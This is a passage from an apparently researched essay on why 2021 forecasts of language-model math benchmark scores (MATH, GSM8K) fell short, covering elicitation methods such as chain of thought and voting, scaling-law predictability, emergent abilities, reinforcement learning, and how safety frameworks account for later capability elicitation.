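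Lucky guesses could favour the original models when they get so many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The original model had at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25, so guessing doesn't explain the result there. Contamination is a more serious concern. Most of the models came from the Qwen2.5 family, and Wu and colleagues found strong evidence that models in that family had memorized MATH test problems. An original model that has seen the answers will look more capable over many attempts. But Yue and colleagues found the same pattern with a Llama model and on programming problems, so contamination probably isn't the whole explanation.

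The test can detect when training adds new ability. Yue and colleagues examined a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained on solutions generated by its much stronger model R1. This model solved more problems than the original no matter how many attempts each was allowed, so training on R1's solutions had extended what it could do. The result doesn't show where R1's own skills came from, and some may have come from the reinforcement learning DeepSeek used to train it.

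Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tested whether a model could already solve the problems it seemed to learn through reinforcement learning. They found 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before this training and right afterwards. When they gave the original model 64 attempts at each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. A single random attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time.

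In another small Qwen model, much of the early gain came from formatting. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, largely because the model used the format more often, in 53.3% of its answers, up from 9.2%. Du and colleagues reproduced this gain without retraining, raising the original model's score to 19.2% by strengthening a few patterns of internal activity associated with layout and arithmetic symbols.

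Training for 2,000 more steps had a larger effect. Accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the team regard as a modest but genuine improvement in reasoning. The reported percentages are all consistent with a test of 120 problems. If the test was that size, the gain has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so some of it could be chance.

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can add ability comes from problems the original model can't solve at all. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a family of artificial problems designed to require unfamiliar strategies. The model solved none of them in 128 attempts each, but solved all of them after several stages of reinforcement learning. With 100 test problems, the original model's average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000 attempts. It might have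 produced a correct solution eventually, but going from almost never to always is hard to describe as just bringing out an existing skill.

A difference in training may explain why the two sides got such different results. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that under the standard method, a model learns nothing from a problem if every sampled solution is wrong, because there is no success to reinforce. Some of the experiments by Yue and colleagues sampled 8 solutions per problem. With that many samples, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will get a useful signal from it less than 1% of the time. Standard training therefore mostly improves a model's performance on problems it can already solve sometimes. Training in stages, or starting with easier problems, can get a model to occasionally solve harder ones.

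Small models could already solve many GSM8K and MATH problems given enough attempts, so reinforcement learning probably helped mostly by making them solve those problems more reliably. That may not be true of the leading companies' models, which are much larger and train for longer on harder problems.

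## Why the forecasts left these methods out

Before the Hypermind contest closed at the end of September 2021, researchers had already tried having models write out their working, giving them extra mathematical training, and generating several outputs and picking the best, which is related to majority voting. A diligent forecaster could have read about all three. But there was little evidence that any of them helped much with mathematics, and the test that forecasters were most likely to see had a negative result.

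### The negative result on MATH

Hendrycks and colleagues had hoped that written steps would help, because a model does more computation when it writes out a solution before answering. If it answers immediately, it does only a little, which may be too little for a hard problem. Half of their fine-tuning examples gave the final answer straight after the problem and half gave a full solution, so that they could later ask the same model for either.

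*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* reported that the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 fell from 6.9% to 5.3% when it was asked for full solutions. The drop was probably real for that model, because 1.6 points is more than three times the standard error of the difference on 5,000 test problems. But no other model was tested this way, and this one was far smaller than GPT-3. Later experiments found that prompting models of that size to show their working did not improve their accuracy.

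Two other experiments in the same paper were more encouraging. Training on worked solutions as well as answers raised the model's accuracy from 6.3% to 6.9% when it gave only the answer, though this gain is barely larger than its standard error. In the other experiment, a 0.7-billion-parameter GPT-2 received part of the official solution as a hint. It scored 6.4% without a hint and about 40% when given the whole solution except the final answer. Reaching 40% without hints had been projected to require 10^35 parameters.

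Hendrycks and colleagues took the 40% as a sign of weakness, since many official solutions nearly state the answer before the end. That reading is fair, but the hint experiment also helps explain the negative result. The small models could make some use of good working but could not produce it themselves. Anyone who expected later models to write better steps therefore had reason to expect the negative result to reverse at some point, but could not tell from the paper when.

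### Earlier signs that working could help

The idea of having a model write an explanation before answering was older than GPT-3. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), Ling, Yogatama and colleagues collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with written explanations, and trained a network to write an explanation before choosing one of five options. The network got 36.4% of the test problems right, compared with 20% for guessing.

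This result supports written reasoning less than it seems to. Three ordinary networks also learned to write an explanation first, and they scored between 20.2% and 20.8%. The successful network could carry out operations such as division while it wrote, whereas the others had to predict the resulting number. It did need the explanations, because without them there were too many possible sequences of operations to search. But most of the problems it solved took one or two operations, such as finding how many cakes are needed for 120 slices if each cake has 10.

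Hobbyists found more relevant evidence. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, a page by the writer Gwern Branwen, people playing with GPT-3 in July 2020 noticed that it failed at most simple multiplication but could get the answer if they set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the steps. Some used OpenAI's interface and others used AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. Branwen publicised the trick at the time as something GPT-3 could do and GPT-2 could not. That difference matters when interpreting the MATH paper, because its negative result came from GPT-2.

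These demonstrations were far from being measurements. In one example, from *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, Zachary Robertson (2020) got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by having one copy of the model pick out the first number while another kept a running total. The model made mistakes and struggled to add large numbers. Robertson admitted almost quitting several times before finding prompts that worked. A reader who tried a similar opening question got a muddled reply that ended by naming a function. Because a person steered every stage, it was hard to tell how much of the skill was the model's.

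The same users concluded that a failed test doesn't prove a model lacks an ability. Gwern (2020) warned in a tweet that sampling "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", and reported that when GPT-3 seemed to fail, a different prompt or different settings nearly always fixed it. Arram Sabeti's blog post *GPT-3* (2020), published the same month, likewise argued that a failure only proves that the prompt didn't work. By this reasoning, GPT-3's 5.2% on MATH was a lower limit on its ability. But the reasoning gives no estimate of how much higher its true ability was, and it applies equally to tasks that a model really can't do.

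Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, developed the hobbyists' trick into something close to a method in February 2021, a month before MATH appeared. They argued that a test demanding an immediate answer deprives GPT-3 of anything like scratch paper. They suspected that this partly explained its poor results on MMLU, later one of the contest's four benchmarks. They proposed keeping the benchmarks and changing how models take them.

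Their method had two parts. They first added a general-purpose sentence such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", with no examples or human guidance. Once the model had finished reasoning, they inserted the words "Thus, the correct answer is" to get a reply that a program could grade. They also warned against letting the model commit to an answer too early, since any reasoning after that would just rationalise it. Both parts of the method resemble what Kojima and colleagues did in 2022.

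They had no score on any mathematics benchmark. Their only accuracy figures were for translating French into English, where a prompt containing just the names of the two languages raised one GPT-3 model's score from 18.7 to 33.3 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to human translations. Ten worked examples in OpenAI's format had raised it only to 27.9. In their one mathematical example, GPT-3 had to apply the function f(x) = x × x twice, starting from 3. It wrote out its steps and correctly noted that f(3) is 9, but answered 27 instead of 81.

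By September 2021, a forecaster could find a plausible explanation of why these methods might work and a usable procedure for applying them, but in the only measurement on the benchmark in question, they had made performance worse. It was defensible to give that measurement more weight.

The other two methods also had precursors. Reynolds and McDonell observed that GPT-3 was much better at noticing errors in a passage than at writing one without errors, and Robertson had suggested using copies of GPT-3 to check its output. Cobbe and colleagues trace their verifier partly to a 2020 system for collaborative storytelling, which wrote several continuations and ranked them using people's preferences. The MATH team had tried mathematical training, and Cobbe and colleagues list two more teams that did so in 2021, one of them with school and college curricula taken from the internet. This matters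 for judging the forecasts because mathematical training, the most ordinary of the methods, later produced the biggest single improvement, raising Minerva's MATH score more than voting did.

### What came just too late

Within two months of the contest closing, there was much stronger evidence for having models write out their steps. In October 2021 Cobbe and colleagues reported that their fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters scored 20.6% on GSM8K when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it didn't. They gave this only two sentences, as a practical note on how to train the model. But it was a controlled comparison of the kind the forecasters had lacked, and writing out the steps roughly quadrupled accuracy, whereas it had lowered accuracy on MATH.

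A paper published in November popularised the word "scratchpad" for the steps a model writes out while working on a problem. Branwen counts both this paper and the chain-of-thought work of 2022 as rediscoveries of what the GPT-3 users had found.

Nobody knows how much these papers would have changed the forecasts, since the GSM8K result came from a larger model and easier problems than the MATH result. But a forecaster who read the GSM8K paper in December would at least have had one result in favor of written working to weigh against the one from MATH.

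### What the forecasters and others said afterwards

Eli Lifland reviewed his forecasting mistakes in July 2022. For both MATH and MMLU, he thought he had underestimated how many easy improvements remained after GPT-3 and how quickly people would make them, given the surge of interest in language models. He also thought he had paid too little attention to how fast scores had risen on earlier language benchmarks. His example was SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks on which models passed the human score in about a year and a half.

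Owain Evans, an AI researcher, made a related point in a comment on Steinhardt's review of the first year. At the time of the forecasts, the only results on MATH came from fine-tuned GPT-2 and few-shot GPT-3, without chains of thought or voting. When people have tried so few models and methods, a low score is weak evidence of what is possible, so the forecast should cover a wide range of scores. Evans suggested that forecasters should have given even a score of 80% by June 2022 more than a 5% chance, though he acknowledged that he had the benefit of hindsight.

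Evans's example of a base rate was LAMBADA, in which a model has to guess the last word of a passage. The record rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year, much like the rise on MATH from 6.9% to 50.3% in fifteen months. But Evans picked the example after seeing the MATH result, and two benchmarks with fast progress aren't enough to establish a base rate. He wanted somebody to plot the history of many benchmarks, and Lifland hadn't seen a thorough analysis either, so a forecaster in 2021 who wanted to use base rates would have had to collect them first.

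The precursors were also harder to identify in 2021 than they are now. Robertson's post is easy to find today because people know what it anticipated, and *The Atlantic* covered this early history in 2026. In 2021 the post was one of a great many about tricks with GPT-3, most of which led to little.

### Which explanation fits

Forecasters could have foreseen these methods by the time the contest closed, though not at an earlier date. *NN Inner Monologue* says that step-by-step prompting "was not predicted" and that users discovered it after GPT-3's release. That discovery was fourteen months old when the contest closed. The size of the effect was still unforeseeable, or at least unmeasured, and so was Google's use of mathematical training, written working and voting together on a very large model before the deadline.

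Forecasters could have expected improvements of this general kind without knowing which would succeed. The contest's rules explicitly allowed models to use scratch space. The MATH paper said that writing out solutions might become useful once a model's own text no longer led it into errors, and its extra exercises had raised scores.

The forecasters left some room for better methods, since larger models alone could not plausibly have produced even the scores they predicted. But they underestimated how much those methods could add.

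Another possibility is that the forecasters' distributions were too narrow regardless of the subject. Lifland's record on Metaculus supports this. When he forecast quantities there, too many results landed in the most extreme 5% of his distributions, and he concluded that his tails were too short on average. His yes-or-no forecasts showed no such problem at the extremes. Metaculus let him combine distributions freely, so Hypermind's interface can't explain that pattern.

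Narrow intervals can explain why 50.3% fell so far outside the forecast range for 2022, but not why the medians for the next three years were all too low, since a forecaster who is merely overconfident should miss in both directions. Nor were forecasters always too pessimistic about AI. Lifland cited an earlier analysis of Metaculus questions that found weak evidence that the community had expected slightly more AI progress than occurred. This suggests that the 2021 errors had a cause particular to language models or to mathematics. Four benchmarks are too few to say much more, especially as two of them depended on the same advances.

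It is harder to tell whether the forecasters missed these methods because they put in too little effort. The crowd earned a few dollars per question, which would not pay for an afternoon reading the literature on prompting. But Steinhardt paid Samotsvety far more and let them submit a forecast of any shape, and they were no more optimistic than the crowd. Paying more for the same kind of work probably would not have fixed the problem. Nobody paid a specialist to spend a week testing prompts on GPT-3, which might have produced a better forecast.

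The surviving records don't show how much of the error came from forecasters not knowing about these methods and how much came from dismissing them. Someone might have entered 12.7% because they had never heard of scratch space, or because they knew about it and dismissed it when GPT-2's score had fallen to 5.3%. The contest collected hardly any written explanations that would distinguish these cases.

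### Leaving room for methods without names

A forecaster can allow for the next improvement without knowing what it will be. Lifland suggested adding a wide, low-weight component to a forecast to cover possibilities the forecaster hasn't thought of. For MATH in June 2022, that could have worked as follows.

Suppose there is a probability w that some team finds a much better approach and reports it in time. In that case the record is equally likely to land anywhere from 15% to 75%. Otherwise progress is gradual, and the record is equally likely to land anywhere from 7% to 15%. For any score x between 15 and 75, the chance that the record is higher is

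P(record > x) = w × (75 − x) / 60

If w is 20%, the chance of a record above 50.3% is 0.2 × 24.7 / 60, or about 8%. The ranges are illustrative, but they show how differently changing w affects the middle and the top of the forecast.

| Chance of a breakthrough (w) | Median forecast | Top of the 90% interval | Chance of more than 50.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.0% | 14.6% | 0% |
| 5% | 11.2% | 15.0% | 2.1% |
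| 10% | 11.4% | 45.0% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 12.0% | 60.0% | 8.2% |
| 40% | 13.7% | 67.5% | 16.5% |

Minerva's score comes inside the 90% interval once w reaches about 12%, or one in eight, and the median hardly moves.

Allowing for a breakthrough also lowers a forecaster's score very little if none arrives. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who sets w at 20% scores only 0.22 points lower than one who sets it at zero when progress is gradual. When the result is 50.3%, the forecaster who sets w at 20% scores about −5.7. A bell curve like the one the group seems to have entered, centred on 12.7% with a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, would score about −39.

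Choosing w is the difficult part. Evans's view that a score of 80% deserved more than a 5% chance implies a high value. Even if a breakthrough could lead to any score from 15% to 95%, w would have to be at least 27%. The flat trend in model size and the failed test of written steps were reasons to choose a lower value. Any value between 10% and 25% looks defensible given what people knew in September 2021, and at 10% the forecast would still have missed Minerva's result.

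The group's own forecast for 2025 suggests a value at the bottom of that range. They gave an even chance that the record would be above 52% by June 2025. If they expected a single leap to take it there, and thought the leap equally likely in any of the 45 months until then, the chance of it coming in the first nine months was 10%. They gave it almost no chance, which makes sense only if they expected steady progress. Evans thought steady progress was unlikely in mathematics, because a model that learns to do elementary algebra reliably can suddenly solve many problems that were all out of reach before.

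## How well benchmark scores can be predicted from scale

When the 2021 extrapolations appeared, nobody could check them against larger models. Researchers have since run many such checks by fitting a curve only to the scores of weaker models, then measuring how far its predictions are from the scores of stronger ones. Most of them measure scale by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because it reflects both the amount of training text and the number of parameters.

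Such curves can work over a tenfold or even a hundredfold increase in compute if developers train and test the larger model in the same way as the smaller ones. Figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) put the training compute of PaLM, the model Google turned into Minerva, at only about eight times GPT-3's. But Google had changed both the training and the testing.

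### Why accuracy can jump while loss falls smoothly

A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 95% gives a loss of 0.05. Average loss over a lot of text falls smoothly as training compute grows, and researchers have followed that trend across a more than ten-million-fold range of compute.

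Accuracy on a math benchmark behaves differently because a solution with one wrong step usually earns nothing. Suppose a problem takes k steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It then solves the problem with probability p^k. For a problem with five steps:

| Chance of getting each step right (p) | Chance of solving the problem (p^5) | Average number of wrong steps |
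|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 0.60 | 7.8% | 2.0 |
| 0.70 | 16.8% | 1.5 |
| 0.80 | 32.8% | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 59.0% | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 77.4% | 0.25 |

Suppose a problem takes five steps, all of which must be right, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. Raising that chance from 0.5 to 0.6 adds less than 5 points of accuracy, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 26. The average number of wrong steps falls by 0.5 in both cases.

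By the same arithmetic, a smooth fall in loss produces a score curve that starts flat. If the loss per step halves with every tenfold increase in compute, and the smallest model gets each step right a quarter of the time, successive models solve 0.1%, 3.1%, 17.7%, 42.0% and 64.8% of the problems. A straight line through the first two scores would put 40% about twelve more tenfold increases away, when it takes two. Real losses fall much more slowly, and real errors are not independent, but a line through very low scores can mislead in the same way.

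### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition, for example, stayed near zero until the version with 13 billion parameters. They also applied the term to methods such as chain of thought, which helped LaMDA only at about 10^23 operations of training compute or more. But another team found that fine-tuning models to write out the steps of eight-digit additions helped those with as few as 40 million parameters.

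In one of their cases, people underestimated what scale could do, which is almost the reverse of MATH, where they underestimated better methods. With one example in its prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected the model's design was the cause and suggested training a different kind of network. PaLM later beat chance with more compute and without that redesign.

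Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that most of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Their explanation is the p^k calculation, with tokens in place of steps. To test it, they had models in the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy seemed to jump with size, but when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was gradual. When they generated more test problems, even the small models did slightly better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit.

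Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this argument. On six emergent tasks, they found that loss improved among small models whose accuracy was still flat, but they could not predict from this at what scale accuracy would start to rise. They also thought that the lack of partial credit did not fully explain the jumps in accuracy, since some occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

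Later evidence has not settled the matter. Snell, Wallace and colleagues scored two multiple-choice benchmarks by the probability that models gave to the right answer, and still saw a flat stretch followed by a rise (*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, 2024). The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not all. In some experiments, training runs that differ only in their random starting point split into those that learn the task and those that do not.

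The two sides disagree more about what is happening inside the models than about forecasting. A finer measure than exact match could have revealed gradual progress on MATH, but a forecaster in 2021 would have had to collect the data.

Accuracy is difficult to predict even from a smoother measure that follows scale closely. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a model's score followed its training compute. On a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when the score was the log probability of the right answer. That share fell to 40% when they compared the right answer's probability with those of the other options, and accuracy followed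 compute less closely still. This is because accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. A model that gives the right option a probability of 40% is correct if the other three get 20% each, but incorrect if one of them gets 60%.

The study explains why benchmark scores are hard to predict from scale, but it did not try to forecast the scores of held-out models. GSM8K and MATH are not multiple-choice tests, but majority voting also depends on the wrong answers a model gives, so knowing how often it solves a problem is not enough to predict its score with voting.

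### Straight lines and S-shaped curves

A curve that is flat near 0%, steep in the middle and flat again near 100% suits accuracy better than a straight line. The simplest version is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × log10(C)))

where C is training compute or the number of parameters, and a and b set the curve's position and steepness.

David Owen of Epoch AI tested such curves in a 2024 study of benchmark predictability. When he extrapolated to models with ten times as much compute, the average error was 6 percentage points for a combined score on a set of hard BIG-Bench tasks and 18 points for individual tasks. Errors on separate tasks partly cancel in a combined score. A forecast for MATH is probably more like one for an individual task, although MATH mixes seven subjects.

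Using an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line greatly lowers the 2021 estimate of the model size needed for MATH. A curve through the scores of the smallest and largest GPT-2 models reaches 40% at about 10^19 parameters, compared with 10^35 for the straight line. For GSM8K, where scores were already between 20% and 35%, the estimate for 80% falls only from about 2 × 10^16 parameters to 4 × 10^15.

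A better curve would have lowered the MATH estimate by a factor of about 10^16, but the estimate would still have been tens of millions of times larger than Minerva. Changing the difference between the two GPT-2 scores by one standard error gives a range of about 10^16 to 10^24 parameters, so sampling error doesn't bring the estimate down to Minerva's size either. A forecaster who chose the right curve would still have called 40% impractical.

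S-shaped curves can also predict scores that are too high. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one that closely matched a model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, over the first 80,000 steps of training but was about 11 points too high at 1.4 million steps. The problem gets worse when the small models score near zero, because many different curves fit equally well. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted a plain S-curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a competition harder than most of MATH. The curve predicted almost 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%.

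### How often the trends hold

Many researchers now predict scores from loss instead of model size, since two models with the same loss tend to do about equally well even if one is larger. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a simple curve relating loss to score on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse as models improved, rose and fell, were noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

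The 39% figure probably slightly understates the share of tasks on which scores can be predicted from scale. Lourie and colleagues classified tasks by how well a simple curve fitted the scores, without testing its predictions on larger models. They also counted flat-then-steep tasks as failures, even though an S-curve might describe them. None of the 46 tasks asked models to write out a solution. Their comparison of two studies that used the same tasks is more worrying. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other, which used a different test setup, including a different number of answer options. On another test, one study found no trend because its models had too narrow a range of losses. The four GPT-2 scores on MATH had a similar weakness.

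The most direct test uses GSM8K and MATH themselves. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, took Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and saved versions from different points in their training. They gave each model many attempts at 128 problems from each benchmark. For pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, they fitted

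−log(pass@k) = E + A / C^α

where C is training compute and E, A and α are constants that differ for each k. They then hid the most expensive model and predicted its GSM8K result from cheaper ones. The forecasts were reliable when the best model in the fit had at least a hundredth of the target's compute. Their typical error was then about 10% of the logarithm, which for a true pass rate of 5% means predicting something between 3.7% and 6.7%.

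The constant E is what remains however much compute a developer adds. With one attempt per problem, E was about 2, which implies that models trained like Pythia would never exceed roughly 14% on GSM8K. With a hundred or more attempts, E was practically zero, which removed the ceiling. The testing procedure can therefore change a long-range forecast, although nobody should take a ceiling so far outside the data literally.

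A hundredfold range would easily have covered the step from GPT-3 to PaLM. A developer with access to the GPT-3 models could have done the same analysis in 2021, and the results would have looked less discouraging with many attempts allowed than with single answers. But Pythia's developers trained every model on the same text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of this research, reports that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stay fixed. Minerva did not meet that condition because it had extra mathematical training.

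### Getting a signal from models that fail

Two newer methods deal with scores near zero by making the test easier for small models and then working back to the original test.

Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning to predict when a model will start to succeed at a task. A fine-tuned model starts to succeed at a higher loss, and so earlier in training, than a model that gets only a few examples in its prompt. More fine-tuning data moves that point earlier still. The team fine-tuned partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data, measured how the starting point moved, and extended the trend down to the handful of examples in a prompt. They held out the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to test the predictions. On all four benchmarks, the loss at which they predicted success would start was within 0.1 of the true value.

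They then removed the better-trained models from the fit to see how early the method would have worked. It succeeded with up to 3.9 times less compute than the first successful model needed on GSM8K and 4.3 times less on MMLU, but only about two times less on the other two benchmarks. One of the intermediate GSM8K forecasts narrowly failed, probably because of noise.

Cobbe and colleagues had already fine-tuned GPT-3 models on different amounts of GSM8K data, so something like this was feasible in 2021. It might have predicted when prompted models would begin to solve grade-school problems, but not how high their scores would go, because the method predicts only the point at which scores start to rise. Its range of about fourfold is also too short to cover the eightfold step to PaLM.

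van Adrichem and colleagues gave models hints. They showed a model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of the words hidden, or let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence its choice of each token. Accuracy rose smoothly with the strength of the hint, even for models that failed without one. More help had much the same effect as more compute, so the team could fit one S-shaped surface to both and read off the accuracy of a large model with no hint.

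The GSM8K forecast used Delphi, a series of models trained in the same way at twelve levels of compute. It was based on models trained with at most 10^20 operations, and its target was a model trained with 10^23, a thousand times more. The forecast was within 3 points of that model's true score of 25.9%, while an ordinary S-curve fitted to the same smaller models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. However, the Delphi forecasts needed several training runs at most of the compute levels. With only one run at each level, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

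This method could have improved the MATH extrapolation most easily, because Hendrycks and colleagues had already given one of their GPT-2 models parts of the official solutions as hints. Repeating that with all four sizes would have shown how much extra help each increase in size was equivalent to. The forecast would still have been for a larger GPT-2 that trained on the same data and answered immediately.

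### Predicting what a new method will add

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried to predict the effect of elicitation. They gathered the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard benchmarks and found that a single number for general ability explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, while three numbers explained about 97%. Within each family, general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but some families gained much more ability from the same compute than others.

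The team then used the three numbers in place of compute. They fitted S-curves to the 47 models with no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and held out 30 stronger ones. On GSM8K they fitted separate curves for answers without working, with a chain of thought, and with a majority vote over five chains of thought. All three predicted the stronger models' scores fairly accurately, and more reliably than curves based on compute or parameters. The benefit of chain of thought grew much more with ability than the benefit of voting did, and it depended especially on a model's general knowledge and programming skill.

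To avoid choosing a curve that just happened to fit, researchers published forecasts in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The forecasts for several supposedly emergent tasks held up, even for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters.

The gain from a known method can sometimes be predicted by fitting a curve to the results of models already tested with it, but this takes dozens of models and can't account for a method that nobody has tried. It would have been little use in 2021, because few models were public and writing out their working didn't help most of the small ones. By the middle of 2022 there was a published method whose gains could be extrapolated, but the main surprise on MATH had already happened.

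### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Training by reinforcement learning has its own curves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

Here R is the share of attempts that succeed, R0 is its value at the start, A is the ceiling, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems for 100,000 hours of processor time. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and tested it on 1,000 problems held out of training. The rest of the run followed the prediction closely. Three shorter repeat runs gave ceilings that varied by about 2 points either way.

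But the ceiling depends on the training recipe. In one experiment, doing the network's last calculation at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer solutions also raised it, but slowed progress at first. Some recipes that led when training used little compute fell behind when it used more. A curve for one recipe is therefore weak evidence of how high the next recipe will score.

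The forecasts are also short-range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares S-curves with straight lines on a logarithmic scale and finds that both fit the data almost perfectly, because most training runs stop before they level off. In mathematics, extrapolations were highly reliable up to twice the compute. That range is useful to a developer deciding whether to continue a run, but forecasting several years ahead means extrapolating across far more than a doubling of compute.

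Developers can also use more compute when a model answers questions. In a chart that OpenAI published with o1, accuracy on AIME rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of that compute. Repeated attempts can produce the same pattern. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of problems that a model solves once in 10 attempts, once in 100 and once in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts, up to 1,000, then puts roughly another third of the problems within reach. Long chains of thought differ from repeated attempts, so this may be only part of the explanation for o1.

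Minerva's results show that the gain from extra attempts depends heavily on picking out the correct answer. Between one attempt and 256, the share of MATH problems for which the 62.5-billion-parameter version reached the correct final answer at least once rose by an average of about 24 points per tenfold increase in attempts, while its majority-vote score rose by less than 7. Both slopes are steeper than GPT-2's 1.3 points per tenfold increase in parameters. A forecaster in 2021 who had plotted accuracy against attempts would have seen that model size was not the only variable to extrapolate from.

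### Allowing for better elicitation in safety evaluations

A benchmark score is roughly a lower bound on what a model can do. Contamination and lucky guesses can inflate it, but otherwise a better prompt, more attempts or some fine-tuning can only reveal more ability. This matters most when developers test for dangerous abilities, because a low score may lead them to release a model that someone else later gets to perform better.

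The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dealt with this partly by committing the company to a new comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated, even if the underlying model was the same. The company counted in calendar time because it had no good way to measure how much those improvements added. Testers also had to forecast informally whether further training and elicitation would raise the results before the next round. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, also updated in 2025, instead used alert thresholds with a margin, meant to warn that a model might reach a dangerous level of ability before the next test. Testers also tried to equip models with the kinds of tools that later users would probably add.

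Testing more thoroughly is expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt by a leading model, capped at 100 million tokens, at a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000. They suggest hints could help here too, for example replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it, but they have not tried this on safety tests.

MATH accuracy rose from 8.8% to 50.3% in less than three months, between Google's announcements of PaLM in April 2022 and Minerva at the end of June. A reassessment due after six months would have come too late to catch this jump. Anthropic's policy also called for a reassessment if automated test results improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in compute. That trigger might have caught the jump, but only after someone had trained and tested the improved model.

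## Whether later forecasts of mathematical ability did better

On 17 July 2022, less than three weeks after Google released Minerva, Steinhardt published his own forecast of the best MATH score for June 2023. His median was 73%, and the actual best score was 69.6%. Unlike most of the 2021 contestants, he also published his reasoning, and he checked it a year later.

### Steinhardt's forecast for June 2023

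Steinhardt and his research group made one estimate by listing possible improvements to Minerva. The most promising was a better way of choosing among its solutions. The 62.5-billion-parameter version had found valid solutions to many problems that majority voting got wrong. Perfect selection could add about 25 points, and Steinhardt could easily imagine a gain of 8. He allowed another 4 points for better training, because DeepMind's Chinchilla, which was trained on more text for its size, seemed about as good as a PaLM-style model four times larger, and an 8.7-fold increase in size had added 7 points to Minerva's score.

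His central guesses for the gains from more mathematical training, better chains of thought and a larger model add up to about 23 points, but he didn't expect all of these improvements to happen. If Google or another large organisation tried to beat Minerva, he expected a gain of 21 points, which would take the record to 71%.

The other estimate came from the calendar. The record had risen by an average of 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and another year at that rate would have taken it to 85%. On other benchmarks, slower gains had usually followed a huge early one, so he guessed that progress would continue at 60% of its earlier pace:

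50.3 + 0.6 × 12 × 2.9 ≈ 71

The agreement between the two estimates is less impressive than it looks. Steinhardt picked 60% partly because his list had convinced him that many easy improvements remained. A slowdown to 40% or 80% of the earlier pace would have given 64% or 78%. (The actual pace was about 55%.)

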